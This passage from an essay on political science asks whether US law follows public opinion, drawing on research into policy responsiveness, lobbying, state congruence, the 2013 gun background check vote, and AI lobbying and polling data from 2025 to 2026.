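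Gilens replied in 2016 that correlated variables make estimates less precise but don't bias them, and that the standard errors already allow for the lost precision. He also found two faults in Bashir's simulation. Bashir had chosen the slopes first and then converted the outcome to yes or no, which cut the true slope from 0.41 to 0.30. Bashir had also generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only about 5 percent of them, those in which each group's preferences, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. Among those, the average estimate for ordinary citizens was 0.11, which helps explain why many were near zero. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were near zero.

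The reply successfully rebuts the simulation. But the near-zero slope depends heavily on the correction for survey error, because an ordinary regression on the uncorrected figures gives implausible results. Putting three variables into one regression also does not prove that any of them affects policy.

Bashir also raised simpler objections that the reply did not address. The three sets of preferences together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Swapping the slopes for average and affluent citizens produces a model that predicts almost as many of the changes correctly. At least nine of the questions concern one trade agreement, NAFTA, so a single victory for the affluent counts at least nine times. The affluent also often fail to get what they want. When at least 80 percent of them wanted a change, they got it 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people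 on median incomes.

### When the rich and the middle disagree

If the affluent really do decide, it should be plainest where the two groups want opposite things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, went back to the same 1,779 policies and looked for those cases. Majorities of the rich (again the 90th percentile) and the middle were on the same side 89.6 percent of the time, leaving 185 disagreements:

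| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle against (107) | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich against (78) | 20 | 58 |

The rich won 98 of the 185 disagreements and the middle won 87, a gap that chance could easily produce. Where the groups were at least ten points apart, the rich won 56 times and the middle 45. If the government had always sided with the rich, the middle would have won none of the 185.

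The near-tie somewhat overstates the middle's influence. Of its 87 wins, 67 were cases where it opposed a change that the government didn't adopt, and the government adopted only about a third of all the proposals in the data. If it had adopted a third of these 185 without regard to either group, the middle would have won about 97 and the rich about 88. So the rich won about ten more than they would have if the government had ignored both groups.

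The adoption rates are relevant to people who want AI regulated because they are asking for a change. Changes that only the rich wanted passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle class wanted. The difference is borderline statistically significant.

The two teams disagree partly because Gilens and Page measured responsiveness while Branham and colleagues measured congruence. If the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing, policy can respond more to the rich without the middle class losing often. Branham and colleagues found that even when both groups were on the same side, that side was about ten percentage points more likely to get the policy it wanted when the rich felt more strongly than the middle class.

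Page and Wlezien debated the data at the University of Michigan in 2016. According to Allen-West, who wrote up the event, Page argued that multimillionaires and billionaires want quite different things from everyone else. Wlezien replied that the results didn't look like "dominance or oligarchy". Neither could settle the disagreement with these polls, because they have no separate figures for people that wealthy.

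The claim that average Americans have almost no influence is therefore shaky, and the claim that they generally lose when they disagree with the affluent is wrong. The finding on interest groups is more secure, because most of the criticism concerned income. It also matters more for AI, where the likely opponents of a law are companies rather than households earning $146,000 a year. One weakness is that business groups had more total influence because more of them were active, and Gilens and Page had added ten industries to the list themselves.

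### Culpepper's quiet politics

All 1,779 policies were ones that some pollster had thought worth asking about. Companies may do best on matters that nobody polls.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this idea in his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules are technical and voters rarely follow them. Political parties therefore left the subject mostly alone, and the managers of large companies tended to get the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this more to expertise than to campaign donations. Legislators defer to experts when they know little about a subject and voters aren't asking about it. Companies can supply those experts, staff the working groups that draft the rules, and explain the subject to reporters.

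Organised interests lose some of their advantage when the public starts to pay attention. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which is also technical but makes people angry. Once it reached the front pages, politicians had a reason to compete over it, and deferring to executives became politically risky. On this account, business power depends on an issue's salience, or how much attention the public pays to it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips have also found that salience affects whether US states follow their majorities.

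Much of AI safety law looks like takeover law. A bill on frontier AI has to specify how much computing power brings a model under the rules, whether the developer or an outsider runs the tests, how soon a company must report an incident, and who may read the results. The choice between a threshold of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations could determine how many companies the law covers, but hardly any voters have a view on it. The companies also know far more about their own models than a committee's staff do.

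The details of an AI bill can still escape public attention, even though AI itself became a prominent issue in 2026, as the response to Coxon's resignation showed. A senator can attack AI companies on television and then accept their definition of "serious incident", because voters won't ask about it. Data centres are easier to see and object to. If Culpepper is right, companies should have more trouble defending data centres than weakening a testing rule, at least until somebody turns the rule into a story that voters can follow.

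### How lobbying works before any vote

A company that dislikes a bill would rather the committee chair never schedule a hearing than have to win a vote, because without a hearing no legislator has to oppose a popular idea in public. Lobbyists can help by raising doubts about the bill's cost, finding another committee that wants jurisdiction over the subject, or proposing a study instead.

If a bill does advance, organised interests try to change its text. For example, a bill might require independent tests of every frontier model before release and fine companies that skip them. One amendment could let developers run the tests themselves, another could delay the start by three years, and a third could replace the fines with a letter from the regulator. If most voters had told pollsters they wanted "safety testing for AI" and a law with that name then passed by 90 votes to 10, anyone looking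 at the vote would conclude that senators had followed the public.

The dataset of 1,779 policies is poorly suited to detecting either tactic. Gilens and Page say they can't tell whether policymakers rejected a proposal or never considered it. They also left out policies with partial or ambiguous outcomes, which may include bills that lobbyists weakened.

*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026) provides a possible recent example. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges that Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act during Senate negotiations. The clause would have given the industry legal immunity from child safety and privacy claims. The accusation comes from an opponent of the company, but it shows how a senator could have voted for a child safety law that took away families' right to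 sue.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Most bills on any subject die in committee, including many that no company knew about, so a bill's failure does not show that lobbyists killed it. To show that, a researcher would need drafts, emails or testimony from people involved in the decision.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

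US law requires companies and lobbying firms to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the third quarter of 2026, Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, found that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Issue One has the fullest breakdown for the quarter before:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
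|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

Spending by those three is rising quickly. POGO, a watchdog group, calculates that they spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year before. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the total. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason for the gap is double counting. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a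 company's own report should already include the fees it paid to outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts the same money twice.

AI is still a small part of the lobbying business. Lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. LegiList puts the firms' total fees that year at $2.8 billion, so AI accounted for less than 5 percent. The disclosures leave out lobbying of state governments and AI super PACs' spending on the 2026 elections.

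AI companies are split over regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered subjects including AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national requirements. Gilens and Page found that business groups seldom split like this, with some on each side of a proposal. On their measure, every company that supports a bill offsets some of the opposition.

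Larger lobbying budgets don't reliably win, either. Gilens and Page cite a study of 98 issues before Congress, by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in which the side with more resources did only modestly better. One reason may be that lobbying often draws in opponents who also spend heavily. Companies' total lobbying spending therefore shows how much they care about AI law but doesn't measure how much of it they control.

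### Predictions for AI law

If organised interests decide what becomes law, an AI bill's chances should depend more on what AI companies think of it than on how well it polls. If two proposals each have 75 percent support, but the large developers tolerate one and unite against the other, the first should be much more likely to pass. Bills should get weaker between introduction and passage, especially in clauses that reporters don't cover. The majority should have a better chance of getting its way when the companies disagree.

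Some strict-looking laws could still pass if this view is right. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) describes big business as "the father of the regulations", with no need to capture them later. The largest developers would benefit from rules that a company with thousands of staff can easily follow but a start-up can't, and they might also benefit from a preemptive national standard. A new federal AI law would therefore not refute this view by itself. Strong evidence against it would be a binding law that passed with its testing requirements and penalties intact, despite joint opposition from the main developers.

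Researchers would have to account for when each company took its position. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the four California bills late. If a company supports a bill because it expects to lose, a simple comparison of company positions and new laws will count the defeat as a win. To make the comparison fair, researchers would need to use what the company said, and what it asked legislators to change, while the bill could still have failed.

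## The view that majorities win when voters care and institutions allow

Companies sometimes lose, and popular proposals sometimes fail even when their supporters have far more money than their opponents. Many political scientists therefore think that majorities tend to win when voters care about an issue and there are few points at which a proposal can be blocked, and often lose otherwise. The US states are a good test of this because they face the same questions at the same time but have different voters and rules.

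### Thirty-nine policies in the 50 states

State laws are hard to compare with state opinion because few pollsters survey every state on every issue, and a national survey of 1,000 people includes only about two from Wyoming. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) addresses this by using multilevel regression with poststratification to estimate each state's opinion from national surveys.

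The researcher first uses the whole survey to model how a person's answer depends on things like sex, race, age, education and state. The model predicts the level of support among each type of person in each state. The researcher then averages each state's predictions, weighted by census counts of each type of person. Suppose the model predicts that 80 percent of graduates and 60 percent of other adults in a state want AI companies to test their models. If 30 percent of the state's adults are graduates, the estimate for the whole state is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 percent. But if a state's residents are unusual in some way the model leaves out, the estimate will make them look too much like people elsewhere.

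Lax and Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education, and compared it with what each state did. States where more people wanted a policy were much more likely to have it, even after Lax and Phillips allowed for other influences. But policy matched the majority only about half the time. Responsiveness was strong but congruence was low, as in the five imaginary states.

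The three largest influences on how often majorities got their way were salience, term limits and the professionalism of the legislature. Professionalism roughly means how well a legislature pays its members, how long it sits and how many staff it has. Lax and Phillips measured salience by counting stories in the New York Times, and majorities got their way more often on subjects the newspaper covered more.

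Interest groups had more effect on whether majorities lost to a more liberal or a more conservative policy than on how often they lost. This may be because a powerful conservative lobby defeats some liberal majorities but also helps conservative majorities win, so the total number of defeats changes little. This is some evidence against the view that organised interests decide everything. But a law on frontier AI might set a majority against a large industry, and few of the eight areas did that.

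Lax and Phillips also found that state policy was more polarised than voters were. A liberal state tends to get the liberal version of a policy even when most of its residents prefer the conservative one, and the reverse happens in conservative states. A state's general politics may therefore affect its AI laws as much as its residents' views on AI do.

### How big a majority has to be

Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, compared ten prominent yes-or-no policies, such as the death penalty and same-sex marriage, with majority opinion in all 50 states. Policy matched the majority in 59 percent of the 500 cases. The rate was 45 percent when the majority was 60 percent or smaller, 55 percent (slightly better than chance) for majorities of 60 to 70 percent, and 78 percent for majorities above 90 percent. Measurement error may explain part of this pattern, since a survey can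 easily mistake a 52 percent majority for a minority, but large majorities are also better able to overcome vetoes and supermajority rules.

If politicians answer mainly to people who care, policy should match the views of people with strong opinions more closely than it matches public opinion as a whole. When Matsusaka counted only people with strong opinions, congruence was 60 percent instead of 59. This is weak evidence against the view, because on seven of the ten policies the majority was on the same side in every state, so leaving out respondents with weaker opinions could rarely change which side was ahead. People can also hold a strong opinion on something without voting on it.

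In *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, Hare and Monogan (2018) repeated Lax and Phillips's comparison for seven immigration and health policies in 2014, when both subjects were more prominent in the news than in 2008. Congruence on those policies had risen from 42 percent to 52 percent.

Their state-by-state counts also make it possible to separate majorities that wanted a policy from majorities that opposed one. Most people in at least some states wanted five of the seven:

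| Policy in 2014 | Average support | States where most people wanted it | How many of those had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making employers check workers' immigration status through E-Verify, a federal system | 86% | 50 | 19 |
| Medical marijuana | 74% | 50 | 23 |
| In-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants' children | 63% | 50 | 17 |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 61% | 44 | 5 |
| Public health insurance for children in a family of four earning $60,000 | 52% | 32 | 21 |

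The other two policies were bilingual education and driving licences for undocumented immigrants, which majorities in every state opposed. Across all seven policies, states had the policy in 85 of the 226 cases where most residents wanted it, or 38 percent. They went without it in 98 of the 124 cases where most residents opposed it, or 79 percent. Majorities that opposed a policy were therefore about twice as likely to get their way. People who want AI regulated are mostly asking for new laws, so 38 percent is a better guide to their chances than the overall 52 percent. It is still a rough guide, because the rate varied widely between policies and the most popular policy did not have the highest rate.

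Hare and Monogan also tested whether larger majorities were more likely to get the policy they wanted, and could not detect any effect of size in either 2008 or 2014. But when they accounted for each state's 2008 policy, they found that states whose policies had moved into line with majority opinion tended to have larger majorities. This makes sense if many laws date from an earlier political period and only the recent changes reflect current opinion.

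The evidence for this is thin. The result is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and Hare and Monogan had data for just two years and no comparison group of policies whose salience had stayed the same. Opinion had also shifted, with support for insuring the children of families earning $60,000 rising from 36 to 52 percent, probably in part because inflation had made $60,000 worth less. Hare and Monogan also found that in 2014 majorities were less likely to win where their state's powerful interest groups opposed them, so salience and lobbying can both matter.

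### When legislators disagree with their voters

*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) examined why legislators so often vote against their district's majority. On the 33 laws that had gone to referendums, 66 percent of legislators' votes matched the majority in their district. When a legislator's ideology agreed with the district's opinion, the figure was 93 percent. When the two conflicted, legislators voted with their district 28 percent of the time and followed their own ideology the rest of the time. Even in districts where more than 70 percent of voters were on one side, legislators who leaned the other way voted with them only about a quarter of the time.

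Some legislators may have misjudged what their voters wanted, but that can't explain a vote in Alaska in 2000. Less than four years after voters banned a form of aerial wolf hunting, the legislature overrode the ban. Every member could look up how their own district had voted, yet about half voted against their district's majority. Alaskans then repealed the new law.

Fear of losing office made little difference either. Legislators with close races were no more likely to side with their voters, and those barred by term limits from running again were about as likely to do so as everyone else. Legislators sided with their voters about 17 percentage points more often on laws that had front-page coverage. But when Matsusaka compared each legislator's votes on different laws, the gap shrank to about 5 points, which could easily be chance. This is weaker evidence that salience matters than Lax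 and Phillips found.

Voters' opinions still affected how legislators voted. A legislator with a typical ideological objection to a law had a 20 percent chance of voting for it if 40 percent of the district supported it, and a 50 percent chance if 60 percent did. But voters seem to get their way mainly by electing people who already agree with them. Matsusaka found that legislators and their districts had the same broad ideology 88 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches came when a district departed from its usual politics, as when a Republican district wanted a higher minimum wage. AI could easily be another such issue if conservative voters want rules on AI but keep electing legislators who dislike regulation in general.

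In about half the states, voters can bypass their legislators by proposing a law and putting it on the ballot. On the ten policies in Matsusaka's earlier study, congruence was 64 percent in the states that allow this and 54 percent in the rest, and the gap grew to 18 or 19 points after adjusting for other differences between states. The power matters most when legislators have a personal reason to resist, as with term limits for legislators, which had the lowest congruence of the ten policies at 32 percent. But the advantage may not be general, since Hare and Monogan found it on their seven policies in 2008 but not in 2014.

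### The public as a thermostat

Public demand for a law may also fall once the law has passed. In the thermostat model, which Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested on American budgets, people compare the policy they have with the policy they want:

*R = P\* − P*

*R* is the demand for more policy, *P\** is the level of policy the public prefers, and *P* is the current level. When a room reaches the temperature set on a thermostat, the heating switches off, even though people still prefer the same temperature.

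Suppose AI regulation is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete ban), and ten voters prefer levels of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The median preference is 55. If existing law stands at 25, demand for more regulation is 55 − 25 = 30, and eight of the ten voters will tell a pollster they want more. If a new law raises the level to 55, demand falls to zero, and only five voters want more. If a serious accident later raises the median preference to 75, demand rises to 20.

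A poll showing that 80 percent of people want more AI regulation therefore doesn't show how much regulation they want. When there is hardly any law, someone who wants a modest disclosure rule and someone who wants a ban on superintelligence will both answer "more".

Wlezien tested the model on US spending between 1977 and 1991, using surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Net support for more spending was the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". After allowing for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, each 1 percent rise in the inflation-adjusted defence budget went with a 2.7-point fall in net support for more defence spending. That is a strong reaction, though it comes from only 15 years of data.

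People reacted much less to spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Wlezien found no clear response to changes in any single programme's budget except welfare's. People did respond to total spending on all five, but a 1 percent rise lowered net support by only about 0.2 points. Wlezien suggests that the news carries little information about individual social programmes, so people get only a general sense of whether spending is rising or falling. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien later studied how the media help people respond to spending changes.

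If AI law is more like social spending than defence, most voters will notice that Congress has "done something about AI" without knowing what the law requires. A weak law, or one about children's use of chatbots, could then reduce public demand for testing frontier models, which would give companies a reason to accept a mild law early. This is a guess from budget data, and laws do not always reduce support for a policy. Support for same-sex marriage kept rising after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide.

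### The background check vote of 2013

Gun control is the standard American example of a large majority that has failed to get a federal law. Since the 1990s, federal law has required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer has a disqualifying record. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, then proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online, but not to sales between friends and neighbours.

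On April 17, 2013, senators voted 54 to 46 in favour of expanding background checks for gun sales, but the proposal failed because the filibuster meant it needed 60 votes. Senate rules allow unlimited debate on most bills, and since 1975 it has usually taken 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Opponents rarely have to give long speeches, because everyone can count the votes beforehand. Q13 Fox's *Senate defeats expanded background checks for gun sales* reports that Senate leaders had agreed this proposal would need 60 votes. Some budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, but a rule about who may buy a gun, or who must test an AI model, would not normally qualify.

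In the roll call that ProPublica published, four Republicans voted for the measure and 41 voted against it, as did five Democrats. One of the five, the Democratic leader Harry Reid, supported the measure but voted no so that he could bring it up again under Senate rules. Counting him, 55 senators supported it.

The Senate defeated a background check measure even though Gallup had found that 91 percent of Americans would vote for a law requiring background checks on all gun purchases. In Gallup's *Senate Defeats Background Check Measure, Which 91% of Public Supports. Why?*, Frank Newport considered several explanations. The vote did not divide by state size, although the 23 smallest states, with only 13 percent of the population, could in theory supply 46 votes against a bill. Majorities in every state probably supported background checks. Newport also pointed to intensity, since senators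 worry about the people who will turn out in a primary or general election because of the issue, and many of those people opposed gun control.

Support was also lower when pollsters asked about the actual bill. In May 2013, according to HuffPost, 81 percent told the Pew Research Center that private and gun-show sales should require checks, while 73 percent wanted Congress to pass the Manchin-Toomey proposal if it came back. The gap was widest among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 81 percent of them favored the checks but only 57 percent supported the bill, and many of the doubters worried that it contained other restrictions or would lead to them. In Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013), 65 percent of all respondents said the Senate should have passed the measure.

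Even fewer people were upset about the result. Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013) reports that 47 percent were angry or disappointed and 39 percent were relieved or very happy. Reason's *Poll* found that nearly two-thirds then wanted the Senate to move on to other issues. The questions differ too much to compare exactly, but a senator who voted no had less to fear than the 91 percent figure suggests.

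### From the ballots of 2016 to the 2022 act

In 2016 supporters put background checks on the ballot in Maine and Nevada, where a filibuster couldn't block them. Maine voted no, with 48.2 percent in favour, and Nevada voted yes by less than one percentage point. Nate Cohn of the New York Times estimated that national surveys had implied 83 percent support in Maine, a figure quoted by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm in NRA-ILA (2022). Money doesn't explain the gap, because the Maine measure's supporters outspent its opponents by more than five to one, according to NRA-ILA (2019).

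Cohn concluded that a national referendum on background checks might well have failed. FAIR, a media criticism group, replied that the gun measures had done no worse than Hillary Clinton, the Democratic presidential candidate on the same ballot. That is true if one counts every vote for president, which gives Clinton 47.8 percent in Maine and 47.9 percent in Nevada. If one excludes minor candidates, her shares rise to 51.6 and 51.3 percent, slightly ahead of the gun measures. On either count, a policy that supposedly had overwhelming support in both parties won about the same share of the vote as the Democratic candidate.

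Background checks fit a broader pattern. In Grossmann's podcast interview *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, Jonathan Robinson discusses work with John Sides and Christopher Warshaw showing that opinion in a state predicts how its residents vote on ballot measures, but that large majorities in polls shrink substantially when people vote. A campaign gives opponents time to find unpopular details, and some unsure voters choose to keep the existing law. Ballot results are also an imperfect measure of opinion, because not everyone votes.

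Nevada's narrow win had no immediate effect. The measure relied on the FBI to run the new checks, the FBI refused, and the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable. The legislature passed a workable replacement in 2019, after Democrats had won the governorship. Maine's legislature also required checks on advertised private sales after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in 2023. In 2025, almost 63 percent of Maine voters approved a law allowing courts to take guns from dangerous people.

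In Congress, the Manchin-Toomey proposal got only 48 votes when it came back in December 2015, after another mass shooting. The House passed bills for universal background checks in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. In May 2022, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within weeks the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 votes to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour despite the NRA's opposition.

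The 2022 act was much narrower than the 2013 proposal. It added checks of juvenile and mental health records for buyers under 21, widened a gun ban for people convicted of abusing a partner, clarified which sellers need a licence, and paid for state programmes to take guns from people in crisis. It did not require background checks on all private sales, though polls still put support for such checks at 80 to 90 percent in late 2025, according to a New York Times essay quoted in Bearing Arms' *NYT Op-Ed* (2025).

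### What the four explanations make of it

Background checks had been acceptable for decades before the 2022 act, since dealers were already doing them, and 55 senators had openly supported extending them. Being inside the Overton window was not enough to get the extension into law. Acceptability may explain the 2022 act better if each party has its own window. Only four Republican senators supported a gun law in 2013, when few Republicans seem to have thought a yes vote was safe. Fifteen supported one in 2022, so someone who thinks law follows acceptance could say that the act came late because it took until then for the vote to become safer for Republicans.

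The NRA's long record of opposition fits the view that organised interests decide, and Gilens and Page's results suggest that such opposition matters. Maine, where the side with much less money won, and the 2022 act, which passed despite the NRA's opposition, are harder to fit into that view. Much of the NRA's strength seems to come from people who vote on guns. The Trace (2022) cites a poll that year in which 45 percent of Republican-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, compared with 40 percent of Democratic-leaning ones. AI companies can outspend the NRA many times over, but they don't have a comparable following of voters who would punish a senator for supporting safety tests.

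If polls overstate demand, that would largely explain the ballots in Maine and Nevada, where support was about 30 points lower than in the polls. It explains the Senate vote less well, because even the polls that found less support showed about two-thirds of Americans in favour of the measure, and a majority of senators also voted for it.

The filibuster is the simplest explanation for the 2013 result, since 54 votes would have been enough under majority rule. States without such a rule did act. Governing reports that Democratic governors in five states signed background-check laws after Newtown. But veto points don't explain why 41 Republicans voted no when most Republican voters told pollsters they supported the bill. A likely reason, based on Matsusaka's work, is that legislators usually follow their own ideology when it conflicts with local opinion. Public attention alone doesn't reliably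 produce laws, either. After the December 2015 shooting, the proposal received fewer votes than it had in 2013, and in 2022 a law passed only after its sponsors had cut it down to what 60 senators would accept.

### What to expect of AI law on this view

If majorities win when voters care and few people can block them, the first binding AI laws should come from states where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. They should come sooner on subjects that voters notice, such as electricity bills, than on frontier model testing. Where citizens can put laws on the ballot, campaigners should be able to bypass a reluctant legislature, but a proposal that polls at 70 percent could still lose.

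A federal law would probably follow a shocking event and be narrower than what most people tell pollsters they want, because the filibuster means it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from each party. The same rule would make it harder for AI companies to get a law preempting state rules. Replacing a few senators who dislike regulation might do more for an AI bill than raising public support for it from 70 to 80 percent.

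The thermostat model also predicts that after Congress passes a prominent AI law, fewer people will say the government does too little about AI, even if the law is weak. Pollsters could check this. If that share stayed high, either people had not noticed the law or they wanted more regulation than before.

Like Overton's and Kingdon's ideas, this view is circular unless researchers measure its conditions separately from the outcome. For AI, they would have to measure salience before a bill comes to a vote, for instance by asking people which issues would change how they vote. The view would be weakened if many voters ranked AI near the top of those issues, one party controlled a state's government, and large majorities there still could not get a law that AI companies opposed.

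## The view that AI polls overstate public demand

The explanations so far assume that a large majority wants laws on AI. Sceptics think the polls show only that many people are uneasy about AI and say yes when a pollster offers them "regulation". If that is all the polls show, legislators who have passed few AI laws are not defying the public.

### Why a yes might mean little

People will give opinions on things they have never thought about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. About a third of respondents took a side on it. The political scientist John Zaller later argued that people rarely have settled opinions and answer polls from whatever considerations come to mind, which depend on the question and on what they have heard lately. Someone who read about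 electricity bills that morning may want AI regulated, but might have hesitated after reading about a new cancer drug.

Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement a pollster shows them. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The pollsters did not say how the switch would work, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree.

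Poll respondents can also support a policy without giving anything up. In 2018 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found that most Americans would pay an extra dollar a month to fight climate change but would refuse to pay ten. The closest question in the AI polls, asked by Gallup in 2025, mentioned slower AI development, which few people would feel as a personal loss.

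Voters who worry about AI may disagree about what worries them most and about the remedy. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI for *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Safety and security was chosen by 44 percent, and the economy and the effects on society by 35 percent each. When asked which three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent the AI companies.

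MediaPost reported that same month that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The two questions differ, since a person can want an agency to regulate AI without trusting it more than every alternative. But an agency looks much less popular when a poll offers other choices.

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in older surveys, where people in Britain and the United States broadly supported regulation but doubted that anyone would do it well. In 2023, 82 percent of US voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate their own industry, and 63 percent of Americans thought government regulators didn't understand new technology well enough. A voter with both doubts might support regulation in a poll and then oppose a real bill after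 learning who would enforce it.

Even a carefully considered poll answer might not settle how a legislator should vote. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On AI, a legislator must consider people a simple poll question leaves out, such as patients who would wait longer for a medical tool, or start-up founders who can't afford a compliance team. Opponents of regulation also argue that premature rules would help China.

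This is a good reason to amend a bill or vote against a bad one, but a poor defence of a committee that never holds a hearing, because its members have not weighed the costs against anything. If legislators may regulate less than voters ask, they could also regulate more if the evidence suggested that AI was more dangerous than most people realised.

### What pollsters found in 2025 and 2026

Several organisations that pay for AI polls have political aims. The AI Policy Institute exists to turn public concern about AI into regulation, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence. Navigator is a progressive project that advises its allies on messages about many issues. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, collected other organisations' results in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the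 source of the 2025 figures below.

Other sponsors have less reason to want a poll to show high demand. Gallup's partner in 2025 was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Rasmussen Reports, a firm with a largely conservative following, pays for its own polls and published its latest in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports the Reuters/Ipsos result, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) result.

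| Date | Sponsor or pollster | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Pew Research Center | US adults | Whether they worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | About 60% not far enough |
| April 2025 | Quinnipiac | Americans | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 69% not enough |
| September 2025 | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes |
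| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | US adults | Whether to pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | 64% yes |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Voters | How to approach developing AI | 80% carefully |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| September 2026 | Rasmussen Reports | 1,074 likely voters | Whether government needs to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market | 64% to 26% |
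| October 2026 | Harvard CAPS/Harris | Voters | Whether a bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% yes |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Voters | Whether the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough, and whether to write new rules | Most say they don't, and want new rules |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Americans | More or less regulation of AI | 66% to 12% |
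| October 2026 | USC | 2,980 Americans | Whether government does too little to regulate AI | 76% too little |

The campaigners' results are not unusually high. The Future of Life Institute found 64 percent support for a pause, a much more drastic step than most other polls asked about, while Gallup and a think tank that worries about China found 80 percent support for keeping safety rules. The majority also holds across different ways of recruiting respondents. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, and support was nearly as high in USC's panel, which recruits people from randomly chosen addresses.

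The campaigners' summaries are less reliable than their numbers. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development", but the polls it lists don't support this. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 17 percent of adults thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, while 40 percent wanted to halt it until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Public Citizen also counts the 80 percent who favoured a careful approach in Fox's poll as support for a crackdown, though many people who build AI would say they favour one too.

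Ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the majority either. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 73 percent of people who use AI every day think the government does too little to regulate it, compared with 76 percent of people who never use it. Navigator found that 57 percent of people who love AI want more regulation. These people may not know how a testing rule would work, but they know what they might lose if regulation made AI worse.

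Support seems to be growing slowly. Navigator's 66 percent was up six points from December 2025. Rasmussen's 64 percent was up three points from March, a change small enough to be chance. Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier. YouGov found in September 2024 that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Comparing that with Navigator's 60 percent from December 2025 would suggest that support had fallen sharply. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that AI polling lacks good long-running surveys that ask the same question each time.

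### How the alternatives change the answer

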